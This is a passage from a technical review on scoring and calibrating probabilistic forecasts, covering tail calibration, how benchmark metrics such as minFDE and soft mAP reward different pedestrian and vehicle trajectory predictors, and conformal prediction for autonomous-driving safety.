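Even with a very large sample, a score may not reveal errors in a forecast's tail, which is the part of the distribution that covers the most extreme values. In 2019 Brehmer and Strokorb proved that for any proper scoring rule, some forecasts with the wrong tail have expected scores arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

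Suppose, for example, that the probability of a river rising more than z metres above its normal level is e^(−z), so that it rises more than 6.9 metres one time in a thousand. A forecast matches this distribution below 6.9 metres but treats any higher level as impossible, placing the remaining probability at exactly 6.9. The expected CRPS is 0.5 metres for the true distribution and 0.5000005 metres for the wrong one. They differ by only one part in a million, although the wrong distribution gives no probability to any flood that would overtop a 7-metre wall.

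The log score would give this forecaster an infinite penalty after the first such flood. But it gives only a small penalty to a forecaster who makes floods beyond some level ten times too unlikely. If that level is the one-in-a-million flood, the expected log score worsens by only 0.0000014, and by even less if the level is higher.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that combining several scores does not solve the problem. Weighted scores have the same limitation, because a forecast can be right just above any threshold, however high, and wrong further out.

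Proper scores can still be useful for rare events despite this result. A strictly proper score still gives the true distribution the best expected score, although by the theorem its margin over a wrong forecast can be arbitrarily small. The theorem is about how forecasts behave at ever more extreme values, so it matters more for quantities such as impact speed, where a predictor may be right about ordinary collisions and badly wrong about the worst ones. It matters less for whether a pedestrian enters the lane, because that is a single event with one probability, which an evaluator can check directly with enough cases.

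### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues respond by checking the calibration of the tail directly. The probability that an outcome exceeds an extreme level is the probability that it exceeds a high threshold t, multiplied by the probability that, once past t, it also exceeds the extreme level. They check these two probabilities separately.

The occurrence ratio for extreme events is the number of times the outcome exceeded the threshold divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities that it would. A ratio near 1 is good. If 10,000 forecasts give probabilities of heavy rain that add up to 40, and heavy rain falls 60 times, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecast probabilities were too low.

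For severity, they take each case in which the threshold was exceeded and calculate

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is where the outcome fell within the part of the forecast above the threshold. Suppose that a forecast gave a 2% probability of more than 15 mm of rain and a 0.5% probability of more than 22 mm, and that 22 mm fell. Then z = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Over many cases, the z values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the extreme events were more severe than the forecasts allowed. The severity ratio for a level u is the share of z values up to u, and it should equal u.

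The severity check avoids the forecaster's dilemma, even though it uses only cases with extreme outcomes, because it compares each outcome only with the part of the forecast beyond the threshold and because the occurrence ratio covers every case. In the simulation described earlier, the extremist gives an average probability of about 80% to outcomes that occur 5% of the time, so the occurrence ratio is 0.06, which shows the exaggeration.

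Neither check is enough alone. A forecaster who overstates the probability of every extreme event tenfold still passes the severity check, because the events' relative probabilities are right. A forecaster who gets the average probability of exceeding the threshold right, but assigns high probabilities to the wrong occasions, can pass the occurrence check and fail the severity check.

Allen and colleagues applied the method to one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018 (81,548 cases). They started from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble, which was too narrow and tended to forecast too much rain, and corrected it statistically in two ways. One correction used a logistic distribution for the rain, which has a fairly light tail, and the other used a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail.

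Both corrections made the forecasts much better calibrated overall, and the logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better. But its tail was too light, and it failed the tests of both occurrence and severity at the 10 and 15 mm thresholds. The extreme value version did much better. At 15 mm its severities fitted well, but its occurrence ratio was borderline (p = 0.04). A weather service that relied on the CRPS and the usual calibration checks would probably have chosen the logistic version, even though its forecasts of heavy rain were unreliable.

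Rain above 15 mm made up about 0.5% of observations, or roughly 400 cases. If these cases were independent, they would be enough to estimate the occurrence ratio to within about 5% (one standard error). A threshold exceeded once in 1,000 cases would give about 80 events and an error of 11%, while one exceeded once in 100,000 would probably give one event or none. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring stations record the same storms. Tail calibration can help an evaluator find problems in forecasts of extremes, but only if extreme events have occurred.

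The approach of Allen and colleagues also applies to only one number at a time, and they leave the extension to several dimensions for future work. To use the approach on a predictor, an engineer would have to reduce each forecast to a single quantity, such as how close a pedestrian will come to the car's path.

### Training for the tail

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to be right about extremes in three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They defined an extreme wind as one above 12.5 metres per second, which occurred about 2.5% of the time. They used a simple linear statistical model, a neural network that outputs the settings of a bell curve cut off at zero, and a generative network that outputs samples.

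None of the three types was reliably calibrated in the tail after ordinary training on the CRPS. Wessel and colleagues trained each network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 copies of the first network had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their calibration in the tail ranged from reasonably good to severely wrong. If a developer kept the copy with the best CRPS, the calibration of its gale forecasts would depend largely on chance.

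They then tried two additions to the training score, a direct penalty for poor tail calibration and the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the changes on later data, compared with training on the CRPS alone. The figures for the two networks are averages over the 100 copies.

| Model | Added to the training score | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Tail penalty | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.8% worse |
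| Linear model | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% better | 16% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% better | 10% better | 0.1% worse |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% better | 42% worse | 1.0% worse |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% better | 1% better | 0.2% worse |

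The linear model's overall calibration error was low to begin with, so it remained fairly small even after rising by 187%, and the tail error fell by more in absolute terms. Even so, the threshold-weighted CRPS seems the better choice here. It achieved most of the improvement in the linear model's tail with a much smaller increase in overall calibration error, and in both networks it improved the tail by about half without harming overall calibration.

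The trade-off arises because the models are too simple or have too little data. A model that could represent the true distribution, and had enough data to find it, would be calibrated everywhere without this trade-off. A linear model has few parameters, so fitting gales better makes it fit ordinary days worse. That is undesirable in a forecast with many users, but it may suit a planner whose decisions depend only on the tail.

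## Experiments that score the same predictors in different ways

The algebra shows which forecasts a metric rewards, but not how much this matters for real predictors. Several research groups have tested this by scoring the same predictor with different metrics. Others have kept the metric fixed and changed the predictor's training or how it chooses its paths.

### Twenty paths without any training

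Kothari and Alahi (2022), in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, wrote a simple predictor by hand. It generates 20 paths from a pedestrian's current velocity, combining five directions (straight on, and 25 or 50 degrees to either side) with four speeds (25%, 75%, 100% and 125% of the current one). The predictor learns nothing from data and ignores everyone else in the scene.

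They compared it with trained models on ETH/UCY, a long-established benchmark of five pedestrian recordings. Each predictor receives 3.2 seconds of walking and forecasts the next 4.8 seconds. The table averages the published results over the five recordings. Each error is the distance from the person's actual final position to the closest of 20 or 3 forecast paths, and a collision is a forecast in which the person walks into a nearby pedestrian.

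| Predictor | Best-of-20 error | Best-of-3 error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made fan | 0.58 m | 1.24 m | 7.3% |
| Trajectory Transformer | 0.68 m | 1.76 m | 8.7% |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.72 m | 1.12 m | 14.7% |
| SGANv2 (Kothari and Alahi's own) | 0.72 m | 1.08 m | 2.8% |
| STGAT | 0.74 m | 1.20 m | 6.1% |

The fan beats every trained model on best-of-20 error, the measure that almost all papers on pedestrian forecasting used at the time. With three paths instead of 20, it drops to fourth, ahead of only the Transformer. The Transformer ranks last because of one recording, on which its error was 4.2 metres. On the other four recordings, the fan comes last.

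The fan is useless as a source of probabilities. If a planner treated its 20 paths as samples, it would assign every pedestrian a 20% chance of veering 50 degrees to the left and a 25% chance of slowing almost to a stop. Two of the trained models collide more often than the fan, so the collision rate would not have singled it out as a poor predictor, although Kothari and Alahi also point to its collisions as a sign that it is one.

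They recommend a small K, such as three, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With two possible outcomes, honest sampling scores best only when K = 2. With K = 3, a forecaster scores best by sampling a 1% event about 9% of the time.

### What happens as the samples multiply

*Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2023) tests scores on artificial paths whose true distribution is known. A point moves along a line in a few random steps. One forecast draws its samples from the true distribution and the other from a distribution that is too narrow. The table shows their scores for the final position, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better.

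| Samples | Closest-sample error, correct forecast | Closest-sample error, narrow forecast | Energy score, correct forecast | Energy score, narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10.5 | 10.7 |

In each row, the correct forecast does better on both scores. But the closest-sample error depends more on the number of samples than on the forecast's quality. The narrow forecast scores 0.8 with 300 samples, while the correct one scores 2.0 with 50. Benchmarks prevent this mistake by fixing the number of samples, K, but results with different values of K are not comparable.

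The energy score changes by only about 2% between 50 and 300 samples. It changes because the usual formula also pairs each sample with itself, which raises a correct forecast's expected score by one part in K, where K is the number of samples (2% for 50 samples). The gap between the correct and narrow forecasts' scores is hardly larger, so evaluators should give both forecasts the same number of samples or use the "fair" formula.

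Shahroudi and Kull then varied the width of the forecast in small steps around the true value. The energy score was lowest at or very near the true width. Plain ADE and FDE gave better scores to forecasts that were too narrow, and averaging over the closest 10% of the samples did not correct this. That average hardly changes with the number of samples, so a stable score can still rank the wrong forecast best.

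In their 2024 paper, Shahroudi and colleagues used up to 28,000 samples. As they had proved, minFDE approached zero as the number of samples grew, both for the correct forecast and for forecasts that were far too wide or centred in the wrong place. The energy scores of the same forecasts settled at different values.

They also showed that evaluators have to apply the energy score to whole paths. In a small example, one forecast has two parallel paths, and the person takes one of them. A second forecast has the same positions at each moment, but its two paths cross, so neither matches the path taken. The energy score is 0.25 for both forecasts when calculated at each moment and then averaged, but 0.30 for the parallel paths and 0.70 for the crossing ones when calculated for the whole path.

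### Nine pedestrian predictors ranked twice

Shahroudi and colleagues also scored real predictors on ETH/UCY. They drew samples from each of three trained networks in three ways: at random, quasi-randomly (which spreads the draws more evenly), and with an add-on network that learns which samples to pick. Each row of the table therefore shows one predictor with only the sampling method changed.

| Network | minADE, random | minADE, quasi-random | minADE, learned | Energy score, random | Energy score, quasi-random | Energy score, learned |
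|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCNN | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| PECNet | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| SGCN | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Learned samples give the best minADE for all three networks. The rankings by minADE and energy score differ most for STGCNN with learned samples, which is joint second of the nine combinations by minADE but eighth by energy score. Learned sampling cuts STGCNN's minADE by 38% but its energy score by only 2%. Most of the apparent improvement came from placing the samples so that one of them was likely to be close to the outcome, which did little to improve the forecast as a distribution. SGCN with random samples is seventh by minADE but third by energy score.

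Other rankings do not change. Learned sampling is best for PECNet under both scores, and quasi-random sampling beats random sampling every time. SGCN with learned samples is first by minADE and ties with the quasi-random version on the energy score. On three of the five individual recordings, SGCN's quasi-random samples have better energy scores than its learned samples, but by no more than 0.03, which may be chance. The choice of score therefore mattered most for the method designed to pick good samples, and much less for the comparison between networks.

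### Training to the metric

Developers can also build a benchmark's metric into training. For distance-based metrics such as minFDE, they often correct only the predicted path that came closest to the recorded one and leave the other five uncorrected, however implausible. Researchers call this winner-takes-all training.

An example from Knoche and colleagues shows how this can affect a forecast. At a junction, going straight and turning right were much more likely than turning left. The network predicted paths only for the two likely options, but widened the uncertainty around those paths until they covered the left turn too. A planner using that density would get a left-turn probability spread across the junction.

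Developers who optimize for window-based metrics, such as soft mAP and the miss rate, often delete near-duplicate paths instead. Some use a radius that grows with the path's length, to imitate how Waymo's window grows with speed.

The two kinds of metric conflict in practice as well as in theory. Two predictors, RMP-YOLO and IMPACT, each have a standard version, which generates extra candidate paths and thins them out, and a version that outputs its six paths directly. The table shows their results on Waymo's test set. Higher soft mAP and lower minFDE are better.

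| Predictor | Version | Soft mAP | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMP-YOLO | Thinned candidates | 0.467 | 1.17 m |
| RMP-YOLO | Six direct paths | 0.383 | 1.09 m |
| IMPACT | Thinned candidates | 0.472 | 1.15 m |
| IMPACT | Six direct paths | 0.443 | 1.05 m |

For both predictors, the version with the better minFDE has the worse soft mAP. Neither number shows which version has learned more about how people drive.

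### Two sets of paths from one distribution

Knoche and colleagues tested their proposal to train on the log score and choose the six paths afterwards. They trained DONUT, a predictor that does well on Argoverse 2, on about 487,000 Waymo scenes. They compared winner-takes-all training with two versions of the log score. One version gives each complete path a single weight. The other lets the weights change at every time step, which makes the distribution more flexible but links the time steps less tightly.

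They use "policy" to mean the procedure that chooses the paths for a particular metric. Both policies start by drawing 3,000 endpoints from the predicted distribution. The minFDE policy then runs the six-point search described earlier from ten random starts and keeps the best result.

The policy for soft mAP places Waymo's window around each of the 3,000 draws and picks the endpoint that lies inside the most windows. It then removes those windows and picks again, until it has six endpoints. Each path's confidence is the share of the 3,000 windows that were removed when its endpoint was picked. If the distribution is right, a path with a confidence of 0.2 will be correct about one time in five.

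The table shows results on Waymo's validation scenes, first for the six paths the network outputs by itself and then for paths chosen by the matching policy.

| Training | minFDE, network's own paths | minFDE, chosen paths | Soft mAP, network's own paths | Soft mAP, chosen paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 1.05 m | 1.08 m | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Log score, whole path | 1.09 m | 1.04 m | 0.34 | 0.49 |
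| Log score, step by step | 1.22 m | 1.02 m | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The choice of paths reverses the ranking on minFDE. The network trained step by step on the log score is the worst of the three when judged by its own six paths, 16% behind winner-takes-all, so a developer who followed the usual procedure would have rejected it. That same network is the best when the policy chooses the paths.

On the test set, Knoche and colleagues entered their best version twice, with the same network weights but different sets of paths. Its soft mAP was 0.50 with paths chosen for that metric and 0.16 with paths chosen for minFDE. The twelve earlier results in their comparison ranged only from 0.38 to 0.48 on soft mAP. The minFDE was 1.33 metres with the first set of paths and 1.03 metres with the second. Each set beat all twelve earlier results on the metric it was chosen for.

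The fall to 0.16 probably exaggerates how different the two sets of paths are. The miss rate, which ignores confidences, rose only from 9% to 12%. Much of the fall may come from the confidences, because soft mAP depends heavily on their order and the policy for minFDE chooses positions but is not optimised to produce useful confidences.

Knoche and colleagues applied the policies to two other predictors. MTR, which outputs 64 weighted paths, improved on every metric. After selection, its minFDE was between 1.06 and 1.07 metres under all three kinds of training, so the log score had almost none of the advantage it had shown with DONUT. The minFDE of one version of QCNet worsened from 1.34 to 2.96 metres. QCNet aligns its uncertainty with the car's last heading, which is wrong once the car turns. To compensate, the network makes the uncertainty rounder and wider, and the policy then spreads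 the six endpoints over places where the car rarely goes.

The policies are tools for evaluation and do not produce paths that a planner could use. They choose endpoints separately for 3, 5 and 8 seconds ahead and match them by rank, so the endpoints may not form a continuous movement. The results come only from Waymo's data. In preliminary tests on Argoverse 2, the step-by-step version seemed to overfit to peculiarities of the training scenes.

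### Whether a worse score exposes miscalibration

Knoche and colleagues argue that if a policy makes minFDE worse, the predicted distribution is miscalibrated. This follows, apart from sampling noise and imperfect searches. If the predicted distribution were the true one, no other six endpoints based on the same information could have a lower expected error than the six the policy chose. The network's own paths did better than the chosen ones for QCNet and for DONUT with winner-takes-all training, so the distributions predicted in those cases must be wrong somewhere.

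An improvement, however, does not show that the distribution is calibrated, and it is almost no evidence of how well the predictor handles rare events. In the earlier example of a car that might swerve, the six paths included the swerve only if its probability was above about 1%. A predictor that gave it 0.5% and one that treated it as impossible would therefore choose practically the same paths and get practically the same minFDE. But a planner with an action threshold of 0.1% would be cautious only if it used the first predictor.

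The policy for soft mAP is slightly more sensitive. An event with a probability of 0.001 appears in about three of the 3,000 draws, and the policy may assign it a path if the more likely futures already have one. That path's confidence would be about 0.001, and Knoche and colleagues note that outliers with such low confidences have little effect on the score. Soft mAP gives extra weight to rare manoeuvres such as U-turns, but most U-turns are not dangerous.

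The policies are therefore a useful test of whether the bulk of the predicted distribution is right. Testing with them revealed a fault in QCNet that did not show up in its usual metric, minFDE. But a predictor could still pass the test if its probabilities for rare events were ten times too low.

### Fitting models of drivers who follow another car

A car-following model simulates how a driver keeps a distance from the car ahead. In a stochastic model, each run gives a different result, so the model predicts a distribution of paths. Engineers fit the model's parameters to recorded driving, and their choice of score determines how random the fitted model is.

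In *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (September 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues compared the energy score with three common ways to fit such a model. The first minimises the average error of all the simulated runs, the second the error of the average run, and the third the error of the closest run (a best-of-K metric). The researchers simulated a driver whose random acceleration had an intensity of 0.47 and tried to recover that number from a single path. The table summarises 50 attempts with each method. The energy score and the three common methods used 500 runs per evaluation.

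| Fitting method | Median estimate (truth 0.47) | Range of the middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of all runs | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Error of the average run | 0.275 | 0.486 |
| Error of the closest run | 0.185 | 0.168 |
| Energy score | 0.382 | 0.221 |
| Exact likelihood (log score) | 0.468 | 0.025 |

Minimising the average error of all runs removed the randomness completely, for the same reason that plain ADE rewards a forecast with no spread. Minimising the error of the average run gave widely scattered estimates of the randomness, because that error does not depend on how the runs spread around their average.

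A less obvious fault of the closest-run method is that its answer depends on the number of runs. In a calculation with normal distributions in 1,200 dimensions, about as many as a recorded path has, the spread that scored best more than doubled as the number of runs rose from 10 to 2,000. An earlier study favoured this method because it recovered the true parameters almost exactly, but that study searched a grid of candidate values that included the true ones.

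Of the four simulation-based methods, the energy score came closest to the true value, although its median was 19% too low. With 12 recorded paths instead of one, the median rose to 0.453. The exact likelihood did far better, but Zhou and colleagues gave it error-free measurements and the true values of all the other parameters. It also requires a formula for the probability of each movement, which many simulators lack.

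In a second model, where the random parameter also shifts the driver's average behaviour, the error of the average run recovered that parameter better than the energy score did. The energy score is also slow to compute, because it compares every run with every other. With 2,000 runs, one evaluation took 824 milliseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds for the closest-run error.

Zhou and colleagues also used recordings of 11 people driving behind an automated car that repeated the same sequence of speeds. Each driver completed up to 12 runs, for a total of 109. Unlike ordinary traffic recordings, these data show how much one person's driving varies in nearly the same situation. On runs not used for fitting, the energy score gave the best predicted distributions of the four simulation-based methods. But the predicted ranges were still too narrow, and both models missed disturbances that persisted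 over time. Choosing the best parameters with a proper score cannot fix a model that is unable to produce the observed behaviour.

The energy score is now also used to evaluate forecasts of animal movement. Kay, Bar and colleagues (2026) made it the main criterion in *MOVEBENCH* after finding that predicting no movement usually gave the lowest expected distance error.

### Few dangerous scenes

These experiments show that the choice of score can change which predictor looks best, but hardly any of them examine dangerous scenes separately. ETH/UCY contains people walking among other people. In the car-following study, drivers followed a car whose movements were planned in advance. Kothari and Alahi's collision rate is the closest to a safety measure, but it counts collisions in the forecasts and does not test whether a forecast would have warned of a real one.

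The results on Waymo's data are averages over very many road users, and an average can improve while the dangerous cases get worse. Suppose one road user in 1,000 is about to do something dangerous. If a new predictor reduces the error by 2 centimetres for everyone else and increases it by 5 metres for that one, its minFDE still improves by about 1.5 centimetres. For comparison, Knoche and colleagues' lead over the next best minFDE was 1.9 centimetres.

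Scoring only the recordings in which something dangerous happened would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. Researchers would instead have to score every scene with a sign of danger that the car could have detected, such as a child standing between parked cars.

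## Calibration measured on recorded human movement

The scores in these experiments combine calibration with the other qualities of a good forecast. A more direct check is to count how often recorded people stayed within the range of uncertainty that a predictor gave. In the clearest test of this kind, the predicted regions were meant to contain pedestrians 99% of the time, but pedestrians left them at least ten times as often as the expected 1%.

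### Outside the 99% region

A Gaussian cloud gives a definite probability to every region of the ground, so recordings can test it. Suppose the cloud for a pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres along her direction of travel and 0.2 metres across it. She ends up 0.5 metres ahead of the centre and 0.4 metres to one side, so her errors are 1 and 2 standard deviations. The sum of their squares is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

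d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = 1² + 2² = 5.

If the clouds are right, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it is at most c is 1 − e^(−c/2). The ellipses at one, two and three standard deviations should therefore contain the person 39%, 86% and 99% of the time. A d² of 5 is on the edge of the 92% ellipse. Over thousands of pedestrians, the observed shares should match these percentages.

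*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, published in March 2026, reports this test for four predictors on the ETH/UCY recordings. The researchers trained each predictor twice, first on the log score and then with their own new method. The test pedestrians walked in the same places as the training pedestrians, which should make good calibration easier. The table averages the results over four sets of recordings.

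| Predictor | In 39% region, log score | In 99% region, log score | In 99% region, new training | Mean error, log score | Mean error, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla LSTM | 48% | 89% | 93% | 1.06 m | 0.78 m |
| Social-LSTM | 54% | 89% | 94% | 0.95 m | 0.77 m |
| Social-STGCNN | 42% | 88% | 88% | 1.48 m | 1.05 m |
| DSTIGCN | 37% | 77% | 96% | 0.56 m | 1.11 m |

After training on the log score, 11% to 23% of the positions fell outside the 99% region, instead of the expected 1%. For three of the four predictors, too many positions also fell close to the centre. The errors therefore had heavier tails than the predicted bell-shaped distributions. A planner that adds up the probability inside its own lane often relies on the outer part of the distribution, where these forecasts were worst.

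The paper's summary measure partly obscures this because it averages the gap between the stated and observed shares over 100 confidence levels, which gives DSTIGCN an average gap of only 0.11. The test also stops at three standard deviations, but the relevant ellipse for an action threshold of 0.001 is at 3.7 standard deviations.

The researchers blame the log score, which they think encourages a network to push d² towards zero. But the log score is strictly proper, and it heavily penalises a cloud that is too narrow whenever the person ends up outside it. Overfitting to small datasets and the wrong shape of distribution seem more likely causes. The researchers also attribute the large errors on one recording to overfitting.

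The new method calculates d² for all the pedestrians in view at each moment, smooths these values into a distribution and penalises its distance from the chi-squared curve. A second penalty keeps the centre of each cloud close to the person's real position. The method raised the coverage of DSTIGCN's 99% region from 77% to 96%, but it did not raise Social-STGCNN's. Because the first penalty pools everyone in view, a network could satisfy it with clouds that are too wide for some people and too narrow for others.

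Much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers tested DSTIGCN on a location missing from its training data. The average gap after the new training rose from 0.06 to 0.15, and with the log score it rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

### A robot among recorded pedestrians

The researchers then placed a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians and had it cross the scene in 268 situations. The pedestrians followed their recorded paths, so they could not step aside. The planner used the predicted clouds to keep the estimated probability of hitting any pedestrian below 20%, which is 200 times the threshold of 0.001 used in the earlier examples.

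Four predictors were each tested on four sets of recordings, giving 16 comparisons. The new training raised the share of successful crossings in ten of them, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. Many of the changes were only one or two runs. The largest improvement was for Social-STGCNN on a crowded university scene, where collisions fell from 29% to 15% of 52 runs.

The result for DSTIGCN on the ETH recording is harder to interpret. The new training nearly tripled its mean error, from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, yet collisions fell from 20% to 9%. The robot also took twice as long to reach its goal. Larger clouds may have made it more cautious, whether or not they were better calibrated. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test the original clouds, all enlarged by the same factor.

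### A separate correction for each forecast

In an earlier study of cars, *CCTR* (2024), Cao, Chen and colleagues tested five predictors on the first Argoverse dataset and concluded that the predictors were overconfident. The simplest remedy, multiplying every predicted variance by the same number, would worsen the roughly 14% of forecasts whose variance was already too large.

They therefore trained a second, small network to set a different multiplier for each forecast. Its inputs include the car's speed and acceleration, the distance to the nearest road user, the number of cars nearby and an overhead picture of the scene. They also trained the predictor itself with an added penalty for differences between the predicted variance and the squared error.

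The paper reports improvements in calibration of 11% to 22%, but these two figures use different measures and baselines. For a predictor called ED-LSTM, the average gap between stated and observed confidence was 11% smaller than with the best rival correction and 15% smaller than with no correction. The 22% is an improvement over no correction on another measure, which compares squared errors with variances.

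The first measure also has a flaw. Cao and colleagues count a position as within confidence level p only if both of its coordinates are at or below their pth percentiles. If the two coordinates are independent, this happens with probability p² even when the forecast is perfect. At the 50% level, for example, only 25% of positions would count, so a perfect forecast would look overconfident. Its average gap over all levels would be about 0.167, which is larger than the five uncorrected predictors' gaps of 0.149 to 0.157. The right benchmark depends on how the coordinates are correlated, but if the researchers computed the measure as they define it, it is weak evidence both that the predictors were overconfident and that the correction helped.

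Another of their results is more convincing. They sorted ED-LSTM's forecasts into ten groups by predicted variance and compared each group's variance with its average error. The correlation was −0.01 before the correction and 0.95 after it, so the original variances did not indicate which forecasts would have larger errors. This tests whether the variances distinguish easy cases from hard ones, but not whether they are the right size, because doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged.

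The paper also reports planning improvements of 17% to 46%. These figures measure how close the planned path came to the one a human driver took, not how safe it was.

### Pedestrians seen through a phone

Calibration measured on one kind of recording may not hold on another. Safaei (2026) tested this in *Probabilistic Pedestrian Forecasts from a Handheld Phone* with a system that could, for example, warn a blind person about people nearby. The software finds people in the phone's video, works out where they are standing and forecasts their positions for the next 4.8 seconds. Each forecast is a map of probabilities over squares 20 centimetres wide.

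Safaei found no public phone recordings with pedestrians' true positions, so he compared each forecast with the position the software itself later measured for the same person. He widened the forecasts to allow for measurement noise. He set aside seven clips and fixed the main analysis before running any forecasts on them. The table shows how often the 90% region contained the person on two labelled datasets and on the phone clips.

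| Time ahead | Drone recordings | First-person recordings | Phone clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 98% | 95% | 86% |
| 2.4 s | 96% | 94% | 79% |
| 4.8 s | 93% | 93% | 76% |

The same predictor was slightly underconfident on the kinds of data it had trained on and clearly overconfident on the phone clips. For people more than 15 metres away, its 90% region for where they would be 4.8 seconds ahead contained the measured position only 43% of the time.

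Checking forecasts against later measurements misses some errors. If the software has the wrong height for the camera, it misjudges all distances by the same factor, so the forecast and the later measurement still agree. The test also leaves out anyone the software loses track of. To recognise a person from one moment to the next, the software searches near where they would be if their velocity stayed constant. Someone who suddenly changes direction can therefore drop out of the test, although such movements matter most for safety. Other errors, such as confusing two people, make the forecasts look worse than they are.

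Safaei also compared the network with a baseline that assumes constant velocity. At 1.2 seconds the network's log score was better by 0.17, which corresponds to giving the measured position a probability density about 19% higher. But 0.13 of that difference came from the roughly 4% of forecasts in which one method missed so badly that it received the maximum penalty. When he recalibrated both methods on other phone clips, the network kept a clear advantage only at 1.2 seconds. At longer horizons, much of its lead seems to have come from the widths of the baseline's forecasts, which he had fitted to different data.

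### Conformal prediction

Engineers can also correct a predictor's regions without retraining it. Conformal prediction uses a held-out set of recordings to find how large a region must be to contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. For a target of 95%, the simplest version works as follows.

1. Set aside 999 recordings that played no part in training.
2. For each one, measure the distance between the forecast position and the real one.
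3. Sort the distances and take the 950th smallest, which might be 1.8 metres.
4. Draw a circle with a radius of 1.8 metres around each new forecast.

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the 999 recordings, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. There is therefore a 95% chance that it is among the 950 smallest and falls inside the circle. In general, with n recordings and a permitted miss rate α, the radius is the recorded distance whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. The method works for any predictor and any distribution of errors, but a poor predictor gets a larger circle.

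The guarantee fails if conditions change, for example when a car moves to a new city. Small miss rates also require a lot of data. For a miss rate of one in 1,000, the engineer needs at least 999 recordings, and with exactly 999 the radius is the largest error among them. For one in a million, the minimum is 999,999. With fewer than the minimum, the only region that satisfies the guarantee is the entire plane. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* also objects that real pedestrian datasets are often too small to split into separate sets for training, calibration and testing.

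The most important limitation for safety is that the guarantee is an average over all scenes. Suppose 1% of scenes are dangerous and the region never contains the person in any of them. If it contains the person in 96% of the other scenes, overall coverage is

0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0 = 95.04%,

which still meets the 95% target. The held-out recordings can satisfy the guarantee without a single correct region in a dangerous scene.

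An engineer can reduce this problem by calibrating each type of scene separately, as long as the car can recognise the type when it makes the forecast. Each type then needs enough recordings of its own. If dangerous scenes make up 1% of recordings, a 99.9% region for them needs 999 dangerous scenes, or about 100,000 recordings in total.

### Separate guarantees for junctions and lane changes

In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrated limits on the forecast error separately for each type of driving, both along the road and across it. They used nuPlan, a collection of more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and a predictor that forecasts several paths for each vehicle over eight seconds. Errors at successive moments are related, so they also modelled this dependence so that the limits would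 cover the whole path and not just each moment separately.

| Type of driving | Coverage, 80% target | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target | Average area, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 82.7% | 88.3% | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |
| Roundabout | 84.8% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 529 m² |

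Coverage was close to or above the target, except for lane changes, where it fell slightly short at 90% and 95%. A case counts as covered if the real path stays within the region around at least one of the predicted paths. A planner would therefore have to treat the regions around all the predicted paths as possible.

These regions are often too large to be useful. At intersections, the average region for the 95% target was about the size of five tennis courts, and a car that kept out of it could hardly cross. Shu and colleagues suggest using only the early part of each forecast. With the 80% target, that part is the first 3.9 seconds in normal driving but only 1.1 seconds at intersections.

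Calibration is by type of manoeuvre, not level of danger, so 95% coverage at intersections could still leave out every driver who runs a red light. Some labels, such as "changing lane to left", also describe what the vehicle is doing, so a car could choose the right region only if it had already recognised the manoeuvre.

### Scenes selected for danger

Other researchers have separated dangerous or difficult scenes from ordinary ones. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) gave each of about 170,000 Waymo scenes a danger score based on features such as speed, braking and time to collision. Few crashes appear in recordings, partly because people act to avoid crashing, so the researchers also calculated what would have happened if a road user had kept going along the lane at the same speed, as a distracted driver might.

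A predictor called MTR was trained on the less risky scenes and tested on the riskiest 20%. The error in the table is the minimum average displacement error (minADE). The collision rate is the average number of collisions between a predicted path and the recorded paths of other road users.

| Basis of the danger score | Error, other scenes | Error, riskiest 20% | Collision rate, other scenes | Collision rate, riskiest 20% |
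|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded future | 0.72 m | 0.75 m | 0.041 | 0.088 |
| Past movement only | 0.73 m | 0.72 m | 0.046 | 0.097 |
| Both | 0.72 m | 0.74 m | 0.044 | 0.100 |

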